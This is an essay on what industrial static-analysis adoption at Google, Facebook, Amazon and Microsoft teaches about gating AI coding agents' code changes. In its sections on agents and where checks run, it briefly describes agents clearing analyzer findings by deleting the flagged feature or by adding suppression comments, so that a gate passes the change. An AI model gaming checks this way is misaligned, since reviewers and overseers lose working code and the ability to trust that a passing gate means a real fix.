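# What Industrial Static Analysis Adoption Teaches About Gating AI Coding Agents

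## Static analysis, gates and coding agents

Static analysis automatically checks source code for bugs or vulnerabilities without running it. When used for security, it is called static application security testing (SAST). An analyzer compares a program's code with a set of rules and reports each violation as a finding. Large software companies have run these tools on their own code for about two decades.

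A gate is a check that runs on a code change before the change can proceed. A blocking gate can stop the change, while an advisory gate only reports what it finds. Companies built their gates for human programmers, and most of what they learned is about which findings programmers act on and when they will tolerate an interruption. Changes from coding agents, language models that write and submit code with little supervision, now go through the same gates.

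### How an analyzer finds a bug

Suppose a web application lets visitors look up an account by its owner's name. In Python, the lookup might read:

```python
owner = request.GET.get("owner")
query = "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + owner + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The first line takes what the visitor typed, the second pastes it into a database query, and the third runs the query. Typing `Ann` returns Ann's account, but typing `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is true of every row, so the database returns every account. This bug is called SQL injection, and the short fix is to pass the name as a parameter, separate from the query text, so that the database library treats it as data. *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, the help page for the rule that covers this bug in GitHub's analyzer CodeQL, recommends this fix.

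The simplest way to catch the bug is a pattern rule. A plain text search for `execute` would match comments and unrelated function names, so modern tools first parse the code into a syntax tree, in which a function call is a distinct kind of node with its arguments attached. A rule can then flag every call to `execute` whose argument is not a fixed string. This catches the third line, but it also flags queries built only from the program's own constants, which no visitor can influence. A narrower rule that flags only calls that join strings inside the parentheses would avoid that false alarm but miss the bug in the example, because the strings are joined one line earlier.

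Data-flow analysis requires more evidence before it reports a problem. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* defines a source as a place where untrusted input enters the program, and a sink as an operation that is dangerous if such input reaches it. Here the source is the visitor's request and the sink is `execute`. The analyzer models how values move through the program and reports only if a path connects the source to the sink. Data-flow analysis in the strict sense follows a value only while it stays the same, so it would lose track of the input on the second line, where joining the strings creates a new value. Taint tracking, the variant that most security rules need, marks the input as tainted and also marks anything derived from it. If the path runs through a sanitizer, a function that makes input safe, the analyzer removes the mark and reports nothing.

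GitHub's *About data flow analysis* lists several obstacles to this precision: library functions whose source code is unavailable, behavior that is determined only at run time, and very large graphs. Analysis within one function is fast, but following a value across a whole program takes far more time and memory. The maker of the Semgrep analyzer recommends at least 8 gigabytes of memory per processor core for analysis across files. An analyzer will also flag safe code if it does not recognize the custom sanitizer that the code uses.

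Three analyzers appear repeatedly in research on this subject, and *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes how they differ. Semgrep matches structural patterns directly on source files and also has some taint rules. CodeQL turns the program into a relational database and runs queries over its syntax, control flow and data flow. Infer, which Facebook develops, summarizes what each procedure does and uses those summaries to analyze the program, which requires capturing the program's compilation. A linter is simpler, usually a set of quick pattern rules for style and common mistakes.

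### Counting the errors

A true positive is a finding on code that really has the reported problem. A false positive is a finding on code that does not. A missed bug, or false negative, is a real defect that the checker did not report. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, provide numbers for all of these. They had the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash write server applications for 84 tasks from a benchmark called BaxBench, three times over, and 166 of the resulting programs worked. The benchmark then attacked each running program, which counted as insecure if at least one exploit succeeded. Set against Semgrep's findings, their percentages give these counts:

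| | Insecure programs | Secure programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 (true positives) | 35 (false positives) | 57 |
| Not flagged | 46 (missed) | 63 (correctly left alone) | 109 |
| Total | 68 | 98 | 166 |

Precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure, here 22 of 57, or 38.6%. Recall is the share of insecure programs that the analyzer flagged, here 22 of 68, or 32.4%. Precision means little without the base rate, the share of all programs that are insecure. Here that was 68 of 166, or 41.0%, so a program picked at random was slightly more likely to be insecure than a flagged one. BaxBench suits Semgrep poorly because the tool's most frequent finding there flags a network setting that the tasks require. These counts illustrate the definitions but don't show how analyzers perform in general.

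An analyzer that reports only when the evidence is strong usually produces fewer false positives but misses more bugs, and loosening the rule usually does the opposite. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, written by the company's engineers, notes that this tradeoff doesn't always hold, and that the rates of false positives and missed bugs are both hard to measure in a live codebase. Nobody knows how many undiscovered bugs there are, and judging every finding by hand would take too long while the code keeps changing. Researchers often don't measure these rates either. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, counted 43 papers that reported precision and 39 that reported recall, compared with 126 that reported how fast the tool ran.

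Companies have therefore turned to measures of what programmers do. The fix rate is the share of reported findings that are resolved by a code change. Google uses a related measure, the effective false positive, which is any finding on which the developer chose to take no action, whether or not it was technically correct. A finding that describes a real fault counts as an effective false positive if its message is so confusing that the developer moves on, while a mistaken finding doesn't count if the developer rewrites the line anyway because the suggestion reads better. For example, one of Google's Java checks flags calls to `contains` on a hash table because the programmer may have meant to search the keys, when the method actually searches the values. Even a programmer who did mean to search the values can make the code clearer by switching to `containsValue`.

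Both measures rely on the reader of a finding using some judgment. When a developer leaves a finding alone, that is weak evidence that it was not worth acting on. It is much less clear whether an agent's response provides the same kind of evidence. A high fix rate from an agent may only show that it acts on whatever findings it receives.

### From task to pull request

A coding agent is a language model connected to a software project through tools. The model writes an action, such as opening a file or running a test. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. The loop repeats until the model stops or hits a limit. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) describes agents as reading a repository (the project's stored code and history), editing files, running commands and committing the result.

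When someone asks an agent to add the account lookup to an existing application, the agent searches the repository for similar pages, drafts a plan and creates a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code untouched. It writes the new page, including the three lines above, runs the project's tests and may correct what fails. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed change to be checked and reviewed before it is merged into the main code. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes much the same sequence, with the agent working in the background.

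*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product team at OpenAI whose agents can, from one prompt, reproduce a bug, fix it, open the pull request, answer review comments, repair a failed build and merge the change. Single runs regularly last more than six hours. Lopopolo warns that this ability depends heavily on the structure and tooling of the team's repository.

An agent treats a finding as more text to work from. In Wynter's experiment, the agent fetched findings through a tool interface, and each one gave the location of the problem and the goal of the repair but not the corrected code. Nothing requires the agent to repair the code the way its author would want. It can clear the finding by rewriting the query or by deleting the new page. Clearing a finding by deleting the functionality that contains the flagged code is feature removal, and a gate that checks only for findings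 will pass it as if it were a fix.

### Where a check can run

The faulty lookup can meet a checker at five points, and the same rule can behave quite differently at each.

The earliest checks run while the code is being written. A human programmer sees them in the editor or as compiler errors. Editor checks have to be quick, and Google wants them done in under a second, ideally in under a tenth of one. An agent's harness can be more intrusive. In one of the methods that Lunghi and colleagues tested, the harness runs Semgrep after each line the model completes. If Semgrep reports a finding, the harness deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the finding to the prompt and has the model continue. In the lookup example, a finding on the third line would leave the unsafe string on the second line in place. If the same finding comes back, the harness therefore discards the whole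 program and starts again.

The next place to run checks is the end of the agent's session, when the code is complete but no person has looked at it. GitHub runs CodeQL then and searches for vulnerable dependencies and leaked passwords or keys, and the agent tries to fix any problems found before it finalizes the pull request. According to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), these checks cover Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex as well as GitHub's own agent. An in-session check is any check that runs while the agent is still working and returns its findings to the agent, whether it runs after every line or once at the end.

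At review, the analyzer examines the proposed change and posts its findings as comments beside the affected lines, for both the author and reviewer to see. This is called diff-time reporting because programmers call the set of lines a change adds and removes a "diff". The author is waiting for a reviewer anyway, so there is time for deeper analysis. Infer takes about 15 minutes on an average change at Facebook, and by default it comments only on problems that the change introduces. Review comments are normally advisory, so the lookup could still be merged with the finding unanswered.

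A check that runs at merge can block a change. Google calls such checks presubmits and uses them for simple rules, such as requiring test files to accompany the code they test. Teams can also block a merge until no findings of a chosen category remain. A blocked change can merge only after a fix or an override. One common override is a suppression, which is a comment or setting that tells the checker not to report a finding. An agent with permission to edit the file can usually add a suppression comment itself.

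The last check is a nightly scan of the whole codebase, called batch reporting. If the lookup has slipped through the earlier checks, it may appear the next morning in a list of everything the analyzer found, and someone has to decide who should fix it. Batch reporting comes late, but unlike checks on individual changes, it covers old code that nobody is changing. That matters when a team adds a new rule or learns of a new kind of attack.

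### Four views of the gate

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* concludes that a checker should report few findings, and only ones that developers trust and can readily fix. Facebook's engineers argue for reporting findings while a developer is making the change, because the same analysis had far more effect during code review than in a nightly list. Lopopolo, writing about a codebase produced entirely by agents, favors strict mechanical rules on architecture and style but few gates that block a merge, because mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up work. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) argues that an agent hunting for vulnerabilities should start from the code and its intended behavior rather than an analyzer's findings, and should validate what it finds before a person spends time on it. Its reason is that an analyzer can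 establish that a sanitizer ran but usually not that it worked. The post still recommends SAST tools as one layer of defense, good at catching known patterns and simple source-to-sink bugs.

These positions give conflicting advice to a team deciding how many findings to send an agent, how sure of them to be, and which ones should block a merge. They can still be compatible. A company could hold the first two together, and Google and Facebook both show findings in code review. The two from OpenAI concern different jobs, keeping a codebase orderly and finding vulnerabilities.

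They disagree about whether lessons about human attention apply to an author that reads every finding. Much of the older advice is based on the limits of that attention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), reviewing earlier research, notes that false positives are a main reason developers ignore or abandon analyzers, and Facebook's programmers complained of having to drop one problem to think about another. An agent doesn't lose working time to such interruptions. If scarce attention were the only problem, a team could send its agents many more findings, including doubtful ones, and accept lower precision in exchange for fewer missed bugs.

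The models that Lunghi and colleagues studied tended to obey findings that contradicted the task, which broke working programs. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. Developers, by contrast, tend to ignore false positives. Their habit of ignoring findings means they miss some real problems, but it also keeps them from making harmful changes. An agent that acts on every finding lacks this protection, so precision might matter as much for agents as for developers, though for a different reason. Human attention also still matters. Lopopolo's team treats it as its scarcest resource, and on most projects a person has to review what the agent submits.

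## The case for few findings that developers trust

A finding prevents a bug only if someone changes the code because of it. Programmers who keep seeing useless findings stop reading the useful ones too, so an analyzer can prevent fewer bugs by reporting more findings. This is the main argument for reporting only a few, accurate findings. Much of the evidence comes from companies that installed a capable analyzer that their programmers then ignored. This happened at Google three times with the same tool.

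### FindBugs at Google

FindBugs, an open-source analyzer for Java by the academics William Pugh and David Hovemeyer, checks compiled programs for some 300 patterns that usually indicate a mistake. One is a method that only calls itself, which runs until the program crashes. *Using Static Analysis to Find Bugs* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2008) reports that Google found and fixed more than 70 such methods in its own code. Google had trouble with FindBugs even though the tool found real mistakes.

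In 2006 a small Google team called BugBot began running FindBugs every night and storing the results in a database, which engineers could browse on a web page. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the page. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the page was outside their usual workflow, and sorting new findings from old ones distracted them. Ayewah and colleagues add that the database could not follow a finding from one version of a file to the next, so the page kept listing bugs that someone had already fixed. In their view, these stale findings put users off more than false positives did.

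The team then tried sorting the findings by hand. David Morgenthaler and John Penix of Google spent half their time on this. Over six months, they evaluated several thousand findings and filed more than 1,000 bug reports. *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2007) breaks down 1,127 findings from the early part of this work. The reviewers judged 193 impossible, meaning the program could never behave as described, and another 127 trivial. Developers had fixed 518 of the remaining 807, or 64%.

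That is a respectable result, but it depended on two skilled people reading everything first. They noticed that filing a report often took more effort than fixing the code. In May 2009 Google tried to spread the work with a "Fixit" week, in which hundreds of engineers across the company reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 FindBugs findings on the list. They filed bug reports for 1,746 of these (44%) and developers fixed 640 (16%), so engineers evidently agreed with many more findings than anyone was willing to fix.

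In the third attempt, BugBot posted findings as comments on changes under review. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* places this after the Fixit, but Ayewah and colleagues described the comments as already in use in 2008, so the attempts must have overlapped. The early signs were good. In six months, more than 200 people confirmed or suppressed thousands of findings. The integration ended in 2011, when Google replaced its review tool. By then, developers had lost confidence in BugBot because of effective false positives, the findings they chose not to act on.

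Personal settings had also caused problems. Each developer could hide findings below a chosen level of confidence, so two people looking at the same change might see different comments. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes developers who gave up on a tool after discovering that teammates were committing new code with the problems it flagged. It also mentions delays that made some comments late or out of date. In 2014 only 35 Google developers ran FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them did so just once.

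The review comments are the best evidence for this view, because people lost faith in the findings even though they appeared in a sensible place. The earlier attempts failed mostly because of where the findings appeared and how much work they took. But the review comments also had delays and inconsistent settings as well as false positives, and nobody separated the effects of the three.

### Correct findings that nobody needs

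Few of FindBugs's unwanted findings were technically wrong. The 2007 paper by Ayewah and colleagues also classified 379 findings in Sun's standard Java library. Only 5 came from faulty analysis. Another 160 described something that could not happen or would have little or no effect, 176 seemed to affect how the program worked, and 38 were serious. The tool was wrong about 1% of the time if only analysis errors count, but a developer who wanted to hear only about problems with consequences would have put the figure at over 40%.

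In one of their examples, code detects an illegal input but crashes while composing the error message because of a second mistake. The finding is correct, but the program was going to stop with an error anyway. Ayewah and colleagues trace such cases to the fact that an analyzer usually has no information about what the code is supposed to do, so it looks for odd or inconsistent code, even though odd code often works.

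Developers also tended to fix newer bugs. After six months of the Google project, the bugs developers had fixed were 5 months old on average, while those still open were 9 months old. Older code has had more testing, its author may have moved to another team, and any edit might introduce a worse bug than the one it removes. Leaving a correct finding unfixed can be sensible when the code has run for years without complaint.

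This is why Google defines a false positive by whether the developer acts on the finding. The definition makes the tool's owners responsible for findings that are confusing, trivial or too much work to fix, as well as findings that are wrong.

### How Tricorder works

Google built the Tricorder platform after these failures. When a programmer sends a change for review, Tricorder runs its analyzers in three stages. Analyzers in the first stage need only the text of the changed files, for instance to check line length. Those in the second need a list of the programs that depend on those files. Those in the third run after the code compiles and examine its syntax tree with every type filled in. Simple results therefore appear without waiting for a build, and even the slowest analyzers finish within minutes.

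Each finding appears as a review comment with the name of the check, a message, a link to a fuller explanation and, where possible, a suggested fix. Most analyzers comment only on changed lines.

Anyone in the review can click the comment's "Not useful" button to open a pre-filled bug report to the analyzer's maintainers. Reviewers can click "Please fix" to turn the finding into a request to the author. If there is a suggested fix, the author can preview it and apply it with a click. Reviewers typically withhold approval until the author has dealt with all comments, so a finding that blocks nothing by itself can delay approval once a reviewer endorses it.

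From these clicks Sadowski and colleagues calculate a score for each analyzer:

$$\text{not-useful rate} = \frac{\text{Not useful}}{\text{Not useful} + \text{Please fix} + \text{Apply fix}}$$

Suppose an analyzer gets 12 clicks on "Not useful", 60 on "Please fix" and 28 on "Apply fix". Its "Not useful" rate is 12%. Under the 2015 rules, a rate of 10% or more put an analyzer on probation, and its maintainer had to show progress. Above 25%, the Tricorder team could turn it off immediately. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, which describes the system as of 2018, gives a stricter rule, under which the team disables any analyzer with a rate above 10% until its maintainer improves it. The team has rarely had to remove one permanently.

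Two cases show how the loop works. An analyzer for Java documentation began on probation, and its maintainer brought the rate below 10%. In week 24 of 2014, a new bug raised the rate sharply. The maintainer used the complaints and click logs to find the cause and released a fix in week 33. In the second case, a check flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function that accepts only the placeholder `%s`. About once a week, a developer complained that the check had miscounted. It was right every time, because the developers had used other placeholders, which the function does not recognize. The team rewrote the message to say that only `%s` works, and the complaints stopped. This removed a steady source of what Google counts as false positives, even though the warnings had been correct.

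Suggested fixes reduce the work of responding to a finding, and a developer who doesn't understand the message can look at the corrected code to see what it means. As of January 2018, code authors applied about 3,000 of them a day. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and "Not useful" received 250 clicks a day. Under the 2015 formula, the overall rate would be about 3%. A later book chapter by Google gives Tricorder's overall effective false positive rate as just below 5%.

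Click rates need some caution because a developer who sees a finding and does nothing about it has met an effective false positive without clicking anything. Clicks also miss successes, since many developers fix a problem in their own editor before a reviewer sees it. In the 2015 data, Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 findings a day, against 716 clicks on "Please fix" and 48 on "Not useful". Most of the findings were on unchanged lines and stayed hidden, and Google could not tell how many of the rest anybody read. Sadowski and colleagues call clicks a good signal of annoyance, which is a narrower claim than saying that clicks measure the error rate.

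Counts of violations in the codebase don't have this weakness. When Tricorder began flagging a redundant call in C++, the number of such calls in Google's codebase dropped sharply, because programmers stopped writing new ones and cleaned up old ones. For several other checks, the number of violations fell or stopped growing.

The feedback loop depends on developers complaining about findings that irritate them. If a coding agent complies with a bad finding without reporting it, the analyzer's maintainer gets no complaint. A company where agents wrote most of the changes going through such a gate would need another way to learn which checks are bad.

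### A higher bar for checks that block

Google also puts checks in the compiler, where a finding stops the build. It sets separate conditions for these, which the two Google papers describe:

| | Compile-time check | Review-time check |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a finding | The build fails | A comment appears |
| Effective false positives | None | Under 10% |
| Fix | Easy, and mechanical if possible | May take thought, with guidance in the message |
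| Subject | Correctness only | Anything with a significant effect on code quality, including style |
| Speed | Adds less than 5% to compile time | Normally done within 5 to 10 minutes |
| Old violations | Google removes them all first | May remain |

The last row involves the most work. Before turning on a compiler check, the responsible team runs it over the entire codebase, generates a fix for every violation and sends each fix to the code's owners for review. The check starts to break builds only after the owners have accepted every fix. The first Java check that Google introduced this way caught code that swapped the two arguments of a test for missing values, so that the test always passed. Google surveyed developers who had received such fixes, and 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% complained of busywork.

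Google gave up on compiler warnings, which appear during a build without stopping it, because developers ignored them. In Java and C++, a check now either breaks the build or moves to code review. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* notes that some teams also ask to block commits, usually for narrow checks of their own that have no false positives. In general, findings need to be more certain when they can cause more disruption.

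### How many false positives people accept

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says in a footnote that the first author initially chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily". It adds that the limit has since proved a sweet spot for developer satisfaction, and that similar systems at other companies use the same cutoff.

Coverity, which began selling an analyzer in 2002, reached its own figures by dealing with customers. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes its sales visits. A salesperson and an engineer ran the tool on millions of lines of unfamiliar code in the morning and presented the results that afternoon. They had no time to pick out the good findings, and the engineer had to explain any result the audience asked about. Users typically labeled confusing messages as false, and Coverity sent people partly to stop customers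 from dismissing serious bugs this way.

The article's best-known number is a false positive rate of 30%. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, a study from Amazon, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues take it to mean that developers ignore a tool once they perceive more than 30% of its findings as false. Pandita (2016) quotes looser wording, that rates above 30% "easily cause problems". Pandita also notes a social reason for this. An expensive tool needs a champion inside the customer's company, and champions tend to have opponents, who can use each false positive to embarrass them. Coverity aimed for a rate below 20% in its stable checks. These figures are a vendor's impressions from long experience with several hundred customers, not measurements of when people stop using a tool.

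For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at one large company, and watched most of them use an analyzer. All 20 thought such tools were worthwhile, but 14 complained about the output, including false positives and the volume of findings, and 15 about how the tools fitted into their work. Nineteen said that many tools don't explain clearly enough what is wrong, why it matters or what to do instead. Some thought they could live with the false positives and long lists if the findings were presented better. This fits the `%s` example and suggests that a team can sometimes get developers to accept an unpopular check without making it more accurate.

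For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey and received 375 replies. They asked for the highest false positive rate that each person would tolerate. Ninety percent would accept 5%, 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%. Christakis and Bird advise tool designers to aim for no more than 15 to 20%. That limit looks generous, since a rate of 15% is already more than over half the respondents would tolerate.

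In practice, though, only 9% of the same people said that they had used an analyzer and then stopped. Of these, 24% stopped because their team no longer required it, 21% because they couldn't find a tool that suited them, often because of their programming language, and 18% because they had moved to a team or company that didn't use one. False positives were not among the three main reasons. They ranked third among the difficulties of using analyzers, after having the wrong checks on by default and poor messages.

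These answers can both be true, because a developer can keep running an analyzer while ignoring it. One respondent said that many people ignored a team's tool because of its false positives. Nearly a third of respondents didn't use analyzers at all, and answers about why people stop are little evidence of why others never start. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that users leave once a tool's false-positive rate passes a fixed percentage. In the observed cases, developers ignore noisy tools, sometimes for years, while team policy determines whether the tools stay installed. Google's 10% threshold works as a rule for running a platform, but nobody has shown that trust collapses at that rate.

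### When a fix rate misleads

If the aim is to show findings that people act on, the obvious measure of a rule is its fix rate. Facebook's engineers used fix rates to compare nightly lists of findings with findings posted as review comments. Measuring the fix rate doesn't require an expert to decide which findings are true, and it exposes bad rules quickly because developers ignore findings from noisy or confusing rules.

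Luo and colleagues accept that use but argue that a high fix rate does not make one rule better than another, partly because the measure rewards easy repairs. Removing a password from source code is simple and almost always right, so rules against stored passwords score well. Replacing a weak encryption method is harder because another program may expect the old method, and changing only one side would break the connection between them. The work may have to wait weeks or months, so developers leave such findings open during review even when they agree with them. Counting every unfixed finding as false, as Google's definition does, penalizes rules about problems that take planning to solve.

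Their other objection is that a fix rate doesn't capture learning. A rule works best when developers stop writing the code it flags, but a fix rate counts only flagged code. For five of Amazon's internal rules, the study followed developers for up to 12 months after their first finding. It recorded each later change that used the same programming functions, whether or not the rule flagged it, and counted relevant code that wasn't flagged as a true negative.

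One rule looks for Java programs that open streams of files and never close them. It produced findings for 246 developers, and 142 of them (58%) fixed the problem before merging. Later, 62 of the 246 wrote the same kind of code again. Of those, 48 wrote it correctly without a reminder, 4 received a finding and fixed it, and 10 received one and left it. The fix rate among developers who got a second finding was therefore 4 out of 14, or 29%. The fix rate alone would suggest that the rule was getting worse, although more than three quarters of the returning developers now wrote the code correctly. Across all five rules, fixed findings settled at around 20% of relevant reviews, so this measure could not be used to distinguish the rules over the long run.

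True negatives did distinguish the rules. Two of the rules check whether a program handles errors when it sends requests in batches, one for a message queue and the other for a database. Developers' comments on the two were almost equally favorable. But among developers with at least three relevant changes, 46% neither learned nor reliably obeyed the queue rule, compared with 28% for the database rule and 81% for a rule about confirming who owns a storage location.

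The evidence for learning is weaker than it looks. Every developer entered the study by breaking the rule, so some would have written correct code the next time even if they had learned nothing. The study had no comparison group, and Luo and colleagues say that none of their results are meant to be statistically significant. These problems don't affect their criticism of fix rate, which depends only on what the measure leaves out.

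The way they counted fixes also matters for agents. A rule counts as fixed if it reported something on an earlier version of a change and nothing on the merged one, so removing the feature would count as a fix, just as repairing it would. This may be a small source of error among human developers, who generally want to keep what they have written.

### The price in missed bugs

The obvious objection is that an analyzer can report few findings because it misses bugs. FindBugs doesn't report a possible crash that depends on whether the program can follow a certain path, because that is often very hard to prove. Coverity's tool skipped constructs that caused too many false reports, and in extreme cases it skipped whole functions or files. Almost all of Google's analyzers examine one function at a time. If a web application reads a visitor's input in one function and builds its database query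 in another, such an analyzer can't connect the two, and many serious security bugs arise this way. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* acknowledges that its conditions for compiler checks exclude many serious problems.

The main reply is that reporting a bug helps only if a developer acts on the report. Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 real bugs. A cautious analyzer reports 40 of them with hardly any false positives, and developers act on 90% of the reports, which removes 36 bugs. A thorough analyzer reports 80 of the bugs along with 80 false positives, so it removes more bugs only if developers still act on more than 45% of the real ones. These numbers are invented, but they show that the better choice depends on how steeply developers' attention falls as false positives increase, which none of the studies measured. The reply also assumes that false positives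 reduce the reader's attention, which may not be true of an agent.

Google also runs noisier checks outside the default set. Specialist teams can run some of them, including some security and privacy analyses, over the whole codebase and examine the results without bothering other developers. Individual projects can opt in to others, and as of January 2018 about 2,500 projects had turned on at least one of roughly 70 optional analyses. A strict limit at the start can make room for more findings later, because developers began asking for more checks once they trusted the default ones. One analyzer that suggests more readable Java was optional at first because users expected it to be noisy, and it later became a default.

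Two limits of Google's data still weaken the case for this view. The figures record reactions to findings, so they leave out the bugs that Google's simple checks missed. They also lean toward minor issues. In the 2015 data, 416 of the 716 daily clicks on "Please fix" were for findings from linters, which mostly check style. High acceptance of style advice is weak evidence that the same approach catches dangerous bugs.

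Developers may also be poor judges of what matters. Christakis and Bird examined 256 incidents urgent enough to call in an engineer at 17 Microsoft services, and 65% came from reliability errors. Yet when they asked developers what analyzers should look for, reliability ranked ninth out of 13 categories. A company that kept only the checks its developers liked might drop some that would have prevented its worst failures.

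How much this matters depends on how much harm a missed bug can do. Google mostly ships software that runs on its own servers, where it can release a correction quickly and cheaply, and *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says the tradeoff may be very different for aircraft or medical devices. Facebook tolerates more false positives in security findings than in others. When Christakis and Bird asked Microsoft's developers to choose, 49.3% wanted fewer false positives even if the tool missed some real problems, and 50.7% wanted the tool to find more real problems.

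## The case for reporting while the change is being made

Programmers may also ignore accurate findings that reach them at a bad time. In 2014, Facebook developers fixed almost none of the bugs that the company assigned to them from one analyzer's nightly list, but they fixed over 70% of the bugs from the same analyzer that appeared as comments on code they had just submitted. Much of the case for diff-time reporting depends on this comparison.

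### One analyzer, two deployments

The analyzer was Infer, which Facebook acquired in 2013 when it bought the startup Monoidics. At first it checked Facebook's mobile apps for two kinds of mistake: using a null pointer, which is a reference to an object that doesn't exist, and failing to release memory or other resources. Both can crash an app. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues explain in *Moving Fast with Software Verification* that such bugs matter more on phones because Facebook can correct its website by changing the code on its own servers, but a phone keeps the faulty version until its owner installs an update.

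The Infer team first ran the tool every night on the whole Android codebase. Team members read the findings and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team had worked hard on accuracy and believed that fewer than 20% of the findings were false positives, but according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, developers acted on almost none of the findings they were assigned.

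The team then had Infer comment on each change when a developer submitted it for review. The fix rate rose above 70%, although the analysis was the same and the team said the false positive rate was too. When Facebook released Infer as open source in 2015, it reported a recent fix rate of around 80%.

The team changed how it deployed Infer, noticed the effect, and later wrote it up, but subsequent accounts make the episode sound more definite. Peter O'Hearn, one of Infer's creators, gives the nightly result as a flat 0% in *Formal Reasoning* and calls the episode "a stark lesson" in *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* (2023). *InferFix* (2023), a paper on automatic repair, describes the episode as a study and cites it as a reason to deliver repairs during code review.

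### Finishing while the review is open

In 2015 a full analysis of Facebook's apps could take more than four hours, far too long for a developer waiting on a review. A linter would be quicker, but many of the bugs that Infer finds involve several functions. One of them was in the encryption library OpenSSL:

```c
revtm = X509_gmtime_adj(NULL, 0);
i = revtm->length + 1;
```

The first line stores the result of a function call, and the second reads a field of that result. If the function returns null, the second line crashes the program. Infer followed a chain of calls five functions deep to establish that the function can return null, and its explanation of the bug has 61 steps.

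Infer avoids repeating this work for every caller by computing a summary of each function, in the form

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

Here $C$ is the function's code. The precondition $P$ describes the memory the code needs to run safely, and the postcondition $Q$ describes the memory after it finishes. For the OpenSSL function, $Q$ includes the possibility of a null result. When Infer reaches a call to that function, it looks up the summary instead of analyzing the function's code again.

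Programmers don't have to write these summaries. Infer works them out by solving a logical problem at each call:

$$H * A \vdash H' * F$$

$H$ is Infer's description of memory just before the call, and $H'$ describes the memory the called function requires. The star joins descriptions of separate parts of memory, and the symbol $\vdash$ means that the left side guarantees the right. Infer finds $A$, the required memory missing from $H$, and $F$, the memory the call does not touch. It adds $A$ to the calling function's precondition and carries $F$ forward unchanged. This lets Infer summarize a function without information about its callers.

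According to Calcagno and colleagues, Infer analyzed the latest version of the apps every night and stored the summaries. When a developer submitted a change, Infer reanalyzed only the modified functions and those that depended on them, and reused the stored summaries for the rest. Facebook had kept the nightly run, but now used it to speed up the daytime analysis. In 2015, the team wanted Infer to comment within ten minutes on average. By 2019, the target was 15 to 20 minutes, including the time to fetch and build the code, and Infer typically met it.

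To report only new findings, Infer also has to recognize the old ones. It computes a hash for each finding from the type of bug and the parts of the error message that don't depend on the bug's location. Line numbers wouldn't work, because if a developer adds ten lines at the top of a file, every old finding below them moves down ten lines and looks new. Infer uses the hash to match findings across edits and leave out those that were there before the change, a kind of matching that Google's BugBot lacked.

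A new finding may involve old code. Facebook's *Pysa*, a 2020 introduction to the company's security analyzer for Python, gives the example of an old function that builds a database query unsafely from a user's ID. This is harmless at first because the calling code looks up the user and passes on the ID from the stored record. Then an engineer speeds up the page by fetching the user and the user's pictures at the same time, so the ID now comes straight from the visitor's request. The edit touches no database code, but it exposes the application to SQL injection. A reviewer could easily miss this, and an analyzer that looks at one function at a time would. Facebook examined its bug fixes in 2017 and found that over half of those for null pointers, security problems and data races (conflicts between parts of a program that use the same memory at once) concerned bugs that spanned several functions.

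### Context and relevance

The jump in Infer's fix rate surprised the team that built it, but Facebook's developers had two explanations. One was the effort of switching context. A developer who receives a finding about other code has to put the current problem aside, work out how the flagged code behaves, and later return to the original problem. During a review, the author is already thinking about the change and expects to discuss it. The analysis therefore also has to be quick, since a comment that arrives after an hour may come too late for the discussion.

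The other explanation was relevance. In a large codebase, it can be hard to decide who should fix a bug. The person who caused it may have left the company, and a developer who knows the codebase may never have worked on the part with the bug. A comment on the change that introduced the bug usually reaches the right person without anyone having to assign it.

These explanations lead to different advice. If switching context is the main problem, a check has to finish while the author is still working on the change. If relevance matters more, a slow check could work nearly as well if it sent new findings each morning to the people who introduced them the day before. Facebook changed the timing and the recipient together, so its comparison can't show how much each contributed. Neither explanation necessarily holds for a coding agent.

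### What else differed

Twenty to 30 findings is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If developers had fixed 2 of 20 findings, for example, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying fix rate would run from about 1% to 32%, far below 70%. That calculation assumes the findings are independent, but one team picked and assigned these by hand, so a few busy developers or poor assignments could have affected many of them.

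Facebook also didn't assign findings to the two deployments at random. The nightly list came first, when the team was new to the company and developers had little reason to trust its tool. Calcagno and colleagues say that persuading programmers to react to findings was one of their biggest challenges, and that they started small and built trust. Some of the later improvement may have come from developers' growing familiarity with Infer.

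The largest difference was that the nightly scan covered code already in the app, while the review comments concerned code that nobody had merged. As at Google, developers may see less need to fix older bugs. Fixing one also means preparing a new change and getting it reviewed, whereas the author of an unmerged change only has to revise it. During review, a colleague also sees the finding and may ask about it.

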